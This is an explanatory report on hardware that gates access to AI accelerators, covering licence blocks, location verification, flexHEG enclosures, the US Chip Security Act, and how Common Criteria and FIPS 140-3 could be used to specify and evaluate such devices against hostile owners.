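# Specifying and auditing the security of hardware that controls access to AI compute

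## Hardware that controls access to AI compute, and how security is certified

AI accelerators are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. Gating hardware is a chip or module that can permit, limit or block the use of an accelerator according to set rules. These rules may concern who holds a licence, where the chip is, how many chips work together, or what sort of computation they perform. Such hardware has attracted interest because export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips but give the authorities little information about a chip after its sale, and because several proposed treaties on AI would need a way for one state to check what another does in its data centres.

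The owner of an accelerator keeps it in their own building, may be wealthy, and may want to escape the rule the gate enforces. Anyone who relies on the gate therefore needs reason to believe that it works and that the owner cannot remove it undetected. Security certification is the established way to provide this assurance for bank cards, passports and encryption devices, and it could do the same for gating hardware.

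### What the hardware does

The simplest way to control access is to make a chip require a renewable digital licence, a signed message that allows that particular chip a stated amount or period of use. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until its owner obtains another. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, has proposed building this into the accelerator itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the design, in which small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, control logic that the chip needs and keep a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Ten thousand blocks would use less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Someone trying to evade the licence would have many separate blocks to defeat, but the blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective barrier around them.

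A chip can also prove roughly where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time t puts the chip within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer, provided that the signing key exists only inside that chip. Network delays make the estimate less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish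 Malaysia from mainland China, but not two buildings in the same city. Proof of location controls access to compute when the chip will not run without it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) includes this option in its design.

Another rule limits how many chips may be connected. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators that exchange data constantly, so a chip that communicates at full speed only with a small fixed group is poorly suited to that job but still usable for smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found limits on bandwidth or latency in five, kill switches in four and offline licensing through firmware in three. The limit on connections is vulnerable to distributed training methods, which Ansari counts among the main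 threats to controls on compute.

The most general design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues set out in a report for the British research funder ARIA. A secure enclosure, which is a physical barrier, surrounds the accelerator, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All traffic between the accelerator and the outside world passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt, sign and observe it. The device could then certify a summary, for instance that a model took less than some stated amount of computation to train, without disclosing the exact figure. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a self-contained circuit erases the secret keys and, optionally, blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

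The guarantee processor's firmware can also enforce a ruleset. Depending on the arrangement, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. The processor could demand a firmware update at regular intervals, say every three months, and block the accelerator until the update arrives. This keeps security fixes current, but it also lets whoever controls the updates block the accelerator by withholding them. Ansari judges that one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks but creates a single point of failure. Ansari adds that the published literature has not yet addressed how much performance is lost by routing all of a chip's traffic through another processor.

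Much of what people call chip security can only report information, such as a chip's location or firmware, and the accelerator keeps running whatever the report shows. If a reporting device breaks or stops reporting, someone has to notice and respond. A device that can refuse to run acts by itself, and it can fail by allowing a forbidden job or by blocking a legitimate one. Its security requirements have to cover both failures. Petrie and colleagues make verification the basic function of FlexHEG and enforcement an option, so a FlexHEG device can be of either kind.

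### The cryptographic parts

A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer computes the signature, a short value, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature is valid for that message. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail, and someone without the private key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. A digital licence is a signed message, such as "chip 4711 may run until 31 March". The signature shows who issued the licence but not whether the owner has already used it, so the chip needs a counter or a random number to detect reuse.

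Checking a signature requires some code and a stored public key. Another check can verify these, but the chain of checks has to end somewhere. It ends at the root of trust, the small part of a device whose correct behaviour all its other security checks depend on. This is typically some read-only memory, a key fixed at manufacture and a little logic. Nothing else in the device can reliably detect a faulty root of trust, which is a good reason to keep it small and let outsiders examine it. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, and Petrie and colleagues recommend them for the guarantee processor.

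Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature. The root of trust checks the first piece of firmware, that piece checks the next, and so on until the device is running. If any check fails, start-up halts. These checks establish where the firmware came from, but signed firmware can still contain mistakes, and an old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature. Devices therefore also need rollback protection, which stops them from accepting older versions.

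Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. As the device starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware. When an outside party requests attestation, the device signs those fingerprints, along with a random number the party supplies, using a key that never leaves the hardware. The party then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. Nvidia already does something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence software checks GPU firmware against Nvidia's root-of-trust certificates through Nvidia's attestation service, as Converge Digest reports. Because Nvidia supplies both the certificates and the service, an inspector who doubts Nvidia gains little from the result.

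### How certification works

In certification, a developer makes claims about a product and an independent laboratory tests them. A certification scheme, often run by a government agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The two most important frameworks for this hardware are Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of almost any kind of IT product, and FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules.

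A bank card can illustrate some of the terms used in Common Criteria. The target of evaluation is the exact part and version of the product that the laboratory evaluates. In this example, it is the card's chip and release 2.1 of its operating software, excluding the plastic, the shop's terminal and the bank's computers. The security target is the document in which the developer states what it claims about the card's security and what the laboratory should evaluate the card against. To avoid negotiating a new security target with every supplier, banks may agree on a protection profile, which is a reusable set of security requirements for payment cards in general. Each supplier then writes a security target that conforms to that profile.

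The requirements are either functional or assurance requirements. A functional requirement specifies what the security features must do, for example that the card locks after three wrong PINs. An assurance requirement specifies what evidence and testing must support the claims, for example that the developer hands over design documents or that the laboratory spends a certain amount of effort trying to extract the key. A card can have an excellent list of security functions with little evidence that they work, or a poor list with strong evidence.

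A certificate means that a specific version of a product met that product's own security target. If the target assumes that every shop terminal can be trusted, the laboratory has no reason to test the product with a malicious one, and the certificate is no evidence of how the product would respond. People often overestimate a certificate because they have not read its security target.

### What exists at the end of 2026

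The deployed technology reports data about chips but does not block access to compute. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was opt-in when the company first detailed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, and became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's server, collects data with read-only access, and sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers cryptographic attestation only for the last two, which excludes the H100, a Hopper chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and communication delay.

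On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim, "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier, however, called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The company has given no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

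Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That would be roughly half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips, based on a count of 20.2 million by the research group Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Some of those chips may come from other makers, but the share is small even if they are excluded.

Few publicly known systems fall between deployed products and paper designs. The H100 already contains counters that record how many operations it performs, and a licence could in principle cap that number. But engineers designed these counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a gate against a hostile owner. Ansari rates purpose-built metering on the chip, which covers both the licence blocks and flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks working prototypes. The rating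 is based on published literature, so it would not reflect a company's unpublished prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough to matter. Treaty-based licensing and internationally agreed rulesets are proposals that depend on this hardware, so they are further off.

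### The Chip Security Act

The nearest thing to a legal requirement is the US Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. In June Huizenga proposed a revised version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, and by November the Senate's version of that bill also contained the Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence package, and cites unnamed sources who described the changes to the package's three chip bills as minimal. Congress had not yet passed the package then, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

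*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered data-centre chip that goes abroad or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Acceptable mechanisms include periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations (formal declarations, not cryptographic ones) by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, location checks through a landmark server, and anything else that the Secretary finds able to show with "significant confidence" that no diversion has occurred. The Secretary could probably satisfy the section with audits and paperwork. It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing, or a location mechanism that needs physical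 changes to hardware, so the Act does not compel gating hardware in the sense used here. The section's requirements also do not apply to chips inside the United States.

Some of the duties have softened from one version to the next. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the main deadline was 180 days in the 2025 version, and objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. The committee's March text, as Rehman quotes it, also requires Commerce to write a rule making companies report any failure to confirm a chip's location, including evidence of tampering. In the June text, the rule "may include" that duty.

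U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) does not set a security standard. Under its full title, Commerce would "issue standards" for these mechanisms, but the June text contains no test method, no role for a laboratory, no mention of Common Criteria or FIPS 140-3, and no description of the attacker a mechanism should withstand. The closest it comes is a requirement that, within two years of enactment, Commerce assess how susceptible various protective methods are to tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. This estimate resembles attack potential, the score evaluators use for the effort an attack needs. It goes into a report to Congress, after which the Secretary has up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms but does not have to do so.

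## Defining the attacker, the assets and the boundary

A security target begins by defining the security problem, which covers what needs protecting, who might attack it, and what the developer assumes about the device's surroundings. The requirements then address that problem, so a laboratory has no reason to test the device against an attacker the developer left out.

Gating hardware is unusual because its lawful owner may be the attacker. With a bank card, the cardholder, the bank and the shop all want the card to work, and the main worry is a thief. Pay-television cards are a closer comparison, since the subscriber holds the card and may want free channels. An accelerator's owner can study it for months in private, buy spare units to destroy, and hire specialists. But the owner also needs protection, because the gate handles their confidential work and can halt their business.

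### What needs protecting

The controller is whoever issues the licences, sets the rules and signs the updates. The controller's private signing keys are probably the most valuable secrets in the system. Anyone who steals the licence-signing key can license any chip, and an enclosure around the chip can't prevent the theft because the key is on the controller's premises. The matching public key in each chip must be impossible to replace, or the chip's owner could install their own and sign their own licences. Each chip also has a private device key for attestation. An owner who obtained a copy of that key could make an ordinary computer look like a compliant chip.

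The rules, the usage meter and the clock need not be secret, but only authorised parties should be able to change them. The meter must never run backwards, even after a power cut. The clock matters because licences expire. If the chip takes the time from the owner's server, the owner can make a one-month licence last for ever. Rules can also fail without any tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) counts it as an attack when someone exploits badly specified logic to make the gate misclassify a workload.

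The owner's confidential workload includes model weights, training data and code. A guarantee processor that observes all of an accelerator's traffic would be a good place to steal them from. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for protection of the owner's intellectual property, as well as tamper protection that might have to withstand attacks by states. The owner's uninterrupted use of the accelerator is also an asset, and protecting it can conflict with protecting the others. Erasing the keys at the first sign of tampering keeps them secret, but a false alarm then leaves the owner without a working accelerator. The security target should therefore specify how many false alarms are acceptable.

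### Three adversarial settings

How strong the protection must be depends on what the owner is willing to do. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. An adversary here is anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company.

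In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little interest in defeating the gate. A cloud company that wants to prove it still has all its chips might be an example. The main dangers here are outside hackers and mistakes, so the signed firmware and secure boot on existing chips may be enough.

A covert adversary cheats only if detection is unlikely. Petrie and Aarne include AI developers under domestic regulation and states under a treaty that relies on verification. A company would have to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and could tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A state could involve hundreds of specialists. A tamper-evident enclosure (one that reveals tampering to an inspector) can be enough against either, provided that inspectors visit. CNAS considers this a relatively feasible next step.

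An openly adversarial owner does not care whether tampering is discovered. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that abandons a treaty and sets thousands of experts to work on its chips. Inspectors would learn nothing from a broken seal that the state had not already announced. The device therefore has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects an attack and disables itself before the attack succeeds. Smugglers arguably belong in this category too. They have far less money than a state, but once the chips are somewhere inspectors cannot go, they have no reason to keep the seals intact.

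An attacker's willingness to be caught is thus separate from its resources, and a security target has to specify both. Ansari sorts attackers by resources into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and states, and concludes that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification. That standard seems right for a state that wants to look compliant, but it would not stop a state that has decided to leave the agreement.

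### Scoring an attack

The attack-potential score has five factors, which Common Criteria (2022) sets out in its Common Evaluation Methodology, the manual that evaluators follow:

- Elapsed time is the total time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out, from less than a day to more than six months.
- Expertise runs from layman through proficient to expert. A further level, multiple experts, applies when an attack needs expert skill in clearly different fields.
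- Knowledge of the target may be public, restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement), sensitive (limited to certain teams at the developer) or critical (known to a few individuals).
- Window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many samples they use up. It is easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and difficult if it takes at least a month or at least a hundred. If the attacker has unlimited access and no risk of detection, it does not count as an obstacle at all.
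- Equipment may be standard, specialised (obtainable without undue effort) or bespoke (specially made).

Suppose an expert with specialised equipment spends just under three months finding a way to make a licence-checking module accept an expired licence. The module's design is public, and the work requires more than a month of physical access. The table below gives this attack two scores, one for the owner and one for an intruder who would have to do the work unnoticed in someone else's data centre. It uses the point values from the methodology's previous version, 3.1, which has the same factors and levels as the current one.

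| Factor | Owner | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: up to three months | 10 | 10 |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge: public | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

A total of up to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and at VAN.5 a product must resist attackers with High potential. The owner's attack would make the module fail VAN.5, but at VAN.4 it would count as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that does not prevent certification. The intruder's attack scores Beyond High, so the module would pass VAN.5 if its security target considered only intruders, even though its owner could still exploit the weakness.

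The knowledge factor can also raise the score without the hardware being any stronger. If only a few people at the manufacturer knew the necessary details, the owner's total would rise by 11 points to 31. Those points mean little against a state whose own engineers helped design the module. They also reward secrecy, while proposals such as flexHEG rely on an open design so that outsiders can check it.

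The level chosen determines what the evaluator looks for. FMV, the Swedish agency that runs the country's certification scheme, explains that a VAN.2 evaluation, which covers attackers with Basic potential, would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The methodology also doesn't expect evaluators to know specific conference papers or university theses at VAN.1 or VAN.2, and includes them in the search only from VAN.3. Researchers often publish new attacks on chips in such papers, so VAN.2 looks too low for a gate with a hostile owner. The point values are a convention, and Common Criteria warns that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

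### One chip or ten thousand

The score above combines the difficulty of finding an attack with the difficulty of using it. Finding an attack should produce a step-by-step description that someone can follow on another device. If a proficient technician with the same specialised equipment can follow that description in less than a day, repeating the attack scores only 7 points on its own (3 for expertise and 4 for equipment), which is Basic.

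If finding an attack costs F and repeating it on each chip costs r, attacking n chips costs F + nr. Suppose F is $500,000 and r is $4,000, including the occasional ruined chip. Attacking one chip then costs $504,000, while attacking 10,000 costs $40.5 million, or $4,050 each. With 20 workbenches that each handle one chip a day, attacking all 10,000 takes 500 working days. If the attack needed only software and cost $1 to repeat, attacking 10,000 chips would cost $510,000, or $51 each, and could be finished in an afternoon.

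The attack is worthwhile if its cost per chip, F/n + r, is less than the value of an ungated chip to the owner. For a large fleet, F/n is close to zero, so a requirement meant to prevent large-scale evasion should set a minimum for r. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, even the slow physical attack adds only about 14% to the cost of the hardware, which an owner with no other way to get a licence might willingly pay.

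Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing sensitive data may require compromising only one device, whereas escaping licensing restrictions may require modifying thousands or millions. F is therefore almost the only defence for model weights. The same holds for a secret key shared by every chip, because extracting it once would compromise the whole fleet, which is a strong reason to give each chip its own key.

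Ansari thinks it is economically implausible for even a highly capable actor to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. That may be true of the most laborious techniques, but at the invented price above, a state could easily afford 10,000 chips. Petrie and Aarne leave the question open, saying it depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost per device. A laboratory should report those quantities separately from the total score. Ansari worries more that a state could plant a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run at almost no cost per chip.

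### Where to draw the boundary

The boundary of the target of evaluation separates what the device must protect from what the developer only makes assumptions about. Petrie and Aarne describe Nvidia's NVL72, a 72-GPU system that illustrates the main choices in drawing this boundary.

| Boundary | What is inside | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Gate and accelerator on the same silicon | Hard to separate the gate from the accelerator | Years of redesign, with the manufacturer's help |
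| Board | Accelerator, memory and possibly a separate guarantee processor | Possible to add to existing products | Easier to detach the gate |
| Tray | Four GPUs, two CPUs and network cards | Covers the connections between them | Repairs may require opening it |
| Rack | 72 GPUs, with the switches that link them | Covers the fastest links | A fault in one part may mean opening the enclosure around all of them |
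| Building | All the racks and their network | Inspectors can see the whole cluster | Guards and cameras may belong to the owner |

A small boundary leaves fewer places to attack, and it moves with the accelerator. If a smuggler pulls a board out of its tray, any protection built into the tray, rack or building stays behind, so export controls need a boundary at the chip or board.

A rule about cluster size depends on connections outside any single chip. Petrie and Aarne list a hidden bridge between two supposedly separate clusters as a possible attack. Either the boundary has to include the links, or the chips have to authenticate each other across them. A larger boundary also has to stay secure through maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If technicians have to open a sealed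 rack after every such fault, broken seals will soon be too common to signal tampering.

Developers can also nest boundaries. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip-level enclosure may still need a larger one to keep tools away from the chip's surface. The controller's signing keys are outside any boundary in the data centre, so the security target has to state how the controller protects them, at least as an assumption.

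### Claims that exclude physical attack

Confidential-computing products use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, to keep data secret from other software and from the computer's operator. A gate built on these products would inherit a large gap in their security claims. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that current products are not secure against physical attacks and rely on an honest manufacturer. Ansari quotes researchers at RAND, an American research institute, who found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for clouds in which several customers share the hardware. In 2025 academic researchers published inexpensive physical attacks that defeated the protections of leading confidential-computing products.

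A cloud customer may reasonably accept this exclusion, since a large cloud company has a reputation to lose and little reason to take its own servers apart. For gating hardware, the exclusion removes most of the claim's value. The claim becomes "the accelerator runs only with a valid licence unless its owner attacks it physically", and the licence is supposed to restrain that owner. The narrower claim still has some use against remote hackers and in a minimally adversarial setting.

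An assumption may also hide the exclusion. The Common Criteria methodology lets evaluators treat an attack as infeasible if a countermeasure in the operating environment prevents it. A security target that assumes a locked and guarded room can therefore remove physical attack from the evaluation without listing it as a threat. The assumption may be sound if an independent inspector controls the room, but it can't be relied on against an owner who employs the guards.

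### The controller as an attacker

Owners have reason to fear the controller too. A controller could refuse licences for reasons outside the agreed rules, or sign an update that copies an owner's model weights. Petrie and Aarne also raise the risk of sabotage by a state, which might plant a flaw that disables accelerators on a signal or at a set time, or one that causes unpredictable errors, much as the Stuxnet malware disrupted Iran's uranium centrifuges. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist any system that gives a few chip-producing states, especially the United States, such power over them.

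One response is to divide the authority. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which sets out the design with thousands of security blocks on a chip, suggests that hardware could require cryptographic consent from several parties before the chip may be used. If a licence needs signatures from all of five states, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If it needs only three, no single state can block a licence, but any three can issue one over the objections of the other two. Ansari reports that proposals for dividing the power to disable chips remain conceptual and lack a detailed design.

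### The back-door objection

Some critics think that a gate would make chips less secure whatever its rules. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches and back doors in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile actors could exploit them. Hoefer (2025) makes a similar case against the Chip Security Act in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. He argues that beacons and "call home" features could be manipulated, and that a tracking system could expose the sensitive locations it was supposed to protect. He also says that operators could send location signals through proxies. This objection is weaker against timed exchanges with a landmark server, because a detour cannot shorten the response time. His concern about exposure is sound, and it means that the record of chip locations is another asset to protect.

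The flexHEG proposal turns part of this objection into requirements. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include excluding intentional security flaws and back doors for secret surveillance or control, and letting third parties verify that the system works as expected. They want the design to be open source so that outsiders can audit these properties. This is a good reply to the charge that a gate must contain a *secret* entrance. However, it is hard to prove that a design has no back door, and a chip can contain one even if its design does not. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique gives sufficient protection against tampering between design and manufacture.

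The objection that a gate adds a point of failure is harder to answer, because a thief with the controller's signing keys can operate the gate through its normal interface. Spreading thousands of security blocks across a chip makes the gate harder for an owner to remove, but it does not help if every block trusts the same stolen key, or if the licensing service is offline for longer than the chips' remaining licences last. The security target should therefore list key theft and licensing outages as threats, and state how much damage one stolen key can do and how long a chip may keep running without contacting the service.

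## Choosing an evaluation framework

Once a developer knows who might attack a gate and what needs protecting, they need a framework that a laboratory can use to evaluate it. Common Criteria fits the evaluation to the attackers and assets the developer describes. FIPS 140-3 has fixed requirements, and they all concern cryptography. Neither framework has ready-made requirements for a compute gate, so someone would have to write new ones for the functions that control access to compute.

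### Common Criteria

The 2022 edition of Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, contains a catalogue of requirements for writers of security targets and protection profiles to choose from. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts eleven classes of functional requirements and eight of assurance requirements.

The functional classes cover security audit, communication, cryptographic support, user data protection, identification and authentication, security management, privacy, protection of the security functions, resource utilisation, access to the product, and trusted channels. Several suit a gate well. Checking a licence's signature falls under cryptographic support, and deciding who may change the rules falls under security management. The resource utilisation class includes a requirement to enforce quotas on what a user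 consumes over a period. This is close to a usage allowance, although it was probably meant for shared computers. If nothing in the catalogue is suitable, authors may define their own requirement, provided that an evaluator can test it.

The Common Criteria assurance classes cover the evaluation of protection profiles and security targets, design documents, user guidance, the product's life cycle, tests, vulnerability assessment, and the combination of separately evaluated parts. Common Criteria groups assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each EAL includes one of the five levels of vulnerability analysis.

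| Level | What it adds to the evaluation | Vulnerability analysis | Attack potential to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests based on a description of the product's interfaces | VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | A basic design description and the developer's own tests | VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | More thorough tests and checks on the development site | VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | A detailed design and the source code or circuit description | VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
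| EAL5 | A design description in structured notation | VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security policy | VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification of the design, with proofs | VAN.5 | High |

A higher EAL means a more thorough examination, but Sun and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product. An EAL6 chip whose security target treats the owner as trustworthy would make a worse gate than an EAL4 chip whose security target treats the owner as an attacker.

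Developers can also raise one requirement without moving to a higher assurance level. Many smart-card chips combine EAL4 or EAL5 with VAN.5, which looks like a sensible starting point for a gate with a hostile owner. Mathematical proof is infeasible for a whole accelerator but may be feasible for a small licence-checking block. O'Gara and colleagues recommend formal verification for the most security-critical components but doubt that anyone could prove every component correct under all relevant conditions.

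Products with high-assurance certificates can still have serious vulnerabilities. In *SoK*, a study of failed and flawed evaluations, Patel (2026), a former evaluator, lists three that researchers found in such products: ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva. All three could expose private keys, such as the device key that a gate uses for attestation.

### Exact conformance

A security target that claims exact conformance to a protection profile must contain all of the profile's mandatory requirements. It may add the profile's optional requirements, but no others. The 2022 edition of the standard added exact conformance, and the United States has retired EALs in favour of it, according to Patel. Buyers benefit because every certified product in a category has met the same core requirements.

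Exact conformance is awkward for a new kind of product. If a developer certifies a licence-checking module against an existing profile for security chips, they may not add a requirement that the module meters usage or stops the accelerator. The laboratory would evaluate key storage and updates, but the certificate would not cover the functions that matter most to the controller. In the US scheme, someone therefore has to write a suitable profile before anyone can certify these functions. Some other schemes still accept a security target that conforms to no profile.

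### Recognition between states

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. Sun and colleagues report that the arrangement had 31 members in March 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them. The arrangement covers evaluations up to EAL2 and evaluations against a collaborative protection profile. An international group of companies, laboratories and government schemes writes each of these profiles, which can include assurance requirements only up to EAL4. EAL4 includes only VAN.3, so members have not agreed to recognise a certificate that depends on VAN.5.

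Recognition goes further in the European Union, where certificates from the EU's own scheme, EUCC, are valid in every member state. EUCC is based on Common Criteria and has been in operation since February 2025. It has two levels, "substantial" for VAN.1 and VAN.2 and "high" for VAN.3 and above. It mostly reserves VAN.4 and VAN.5 for fields in which laboratories have agreed on attack methods and how to score them. These fields include smart cards and "hardware devices with security boxes". The second field includes payment terminals and seems to be the natural category for a flexHEG device in its secure enclosure.

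China has adopted the standard as GB/T 18336 but does not belong to the recognition arrangement. Sun and colleagues note that Russia is not a member either. An AI treaty that included China could use Common Criteria as a shared language for requirements, but the parties would still have to agree on whose laboratories to trust, perhaps by having laboratories from both sides evaluate the same samples.

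### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 adopts the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. It applies to cryptographic modules, meaning hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptography within a defined boundary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart run the validation programme. The requirements fall into eleven areas:

- specification of the module
- interfaces
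- roles, services and authentication
- software and firmware security
- operational environment
- physical security
- non-invasive security, which concerns attacks that leave the module intact
- management of keys and other sensitive values
- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance
- mitigation of other attacks

Level 1 requires correct cryptography but little physical protection. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence and that operators have separate roles. Level 3 also requires the module to respond when someone opens it and to identify each operator individually. Level 4 requires the module to detect intrusion from any direction and to protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

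A module receives a level for each applicable area, and its overall level is the lowest of them. NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which shows modules currently in the validation programme, lists Apple's Secure Key Store at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. A buyer of gating hardware should specify a level for each area, because an overall "Level 2" could mean either good or poor physical protection.

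The laboratory follows a set of test requirements derived from the standard (NIST, 2016), which makes results easier to compare than those of an open-ended search for weaknesses. But FIPS 140-3 has no counterpart to VAN.5, in which evaluators look for any attack within a given attack potential. A FIPS certificate could give good evidence that a gate verifies licence signatures correctly and protects its device key, but not that the accelerator stops when the signature is wrong, because stopping an accelerator is not a cryptographic function.

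### Lighter schemes

SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, is a simplified form of Common Criteria for connected devices. PSA Certified, a scheme developed by the chip designer Arm and several laboratories, accepts SESIP evaluations. PSA Certified (2022) offers a Level 3 profile for individual components of a root of trust, such as a circuit block used in many chips. The component must have a unique identity and withstand physical attack. It must also accept secure updates, unless the developer can justify leaving them out.

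Reusing a component could save a gate's developer a lot of work, since the same root of trust might serve several generations of accelerator. But the complete chip does not automatically meet the requirements that the component meets. The profile also requires the component's surroundings to ensure certain things, for example that the people who sign firmware updates can be trusted. In a gate, those people work for the controller, whom the owner may have good reason to fear.

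The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a programme of independent firmware reviews called S.A.F.E. An approved company reviews a vendor's firmware and issues a short signed report, which lists unresolved vulnerabilities and includes a fingerprint of the firmware reviewed. An inspector can compare this fingerprint with the one in a device's attestation. These reviews suit firmware that changes often, but they do not replace physical tests of the chip.

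### The closest protection profiles

A dedicated security component, such as the secure processor in a phone, is a small, isolated processor with its own firmware that stores and uses keys for a larger device. This kind of component resembles the part of a gate that checks licences, so the nearest existing profile is DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025). DSC-iTC is an international group whose contributors include Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories, and the American and British certification schemes.

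Version 2.1 covers much of what a gate needs. The threats it addresses include physical probing, deliberately induced faults, malicious updates, and rollback to older, vulnerable firmware. Its mandatory requirements cover resistance to physical attack, self-tests, a root of trust, and protection against replayed authorisations. It also has requirements for a reliable clock and reports on the device's state, but not every product has to meet them.

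However, DSC-iTC assumes that someone can revoke the credentials on a lost or stolen device, so an attacker has only limited access to it. It therefore states that "the device owner is not seen as an attacker". But a gate's owner has unlimited access to the device, and nobody will report it stolen. The profile also requires only VAN.1, the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, so a module's certificate can cover resistance to physical attack even though the laboratory considered only attackers with Basic potential.

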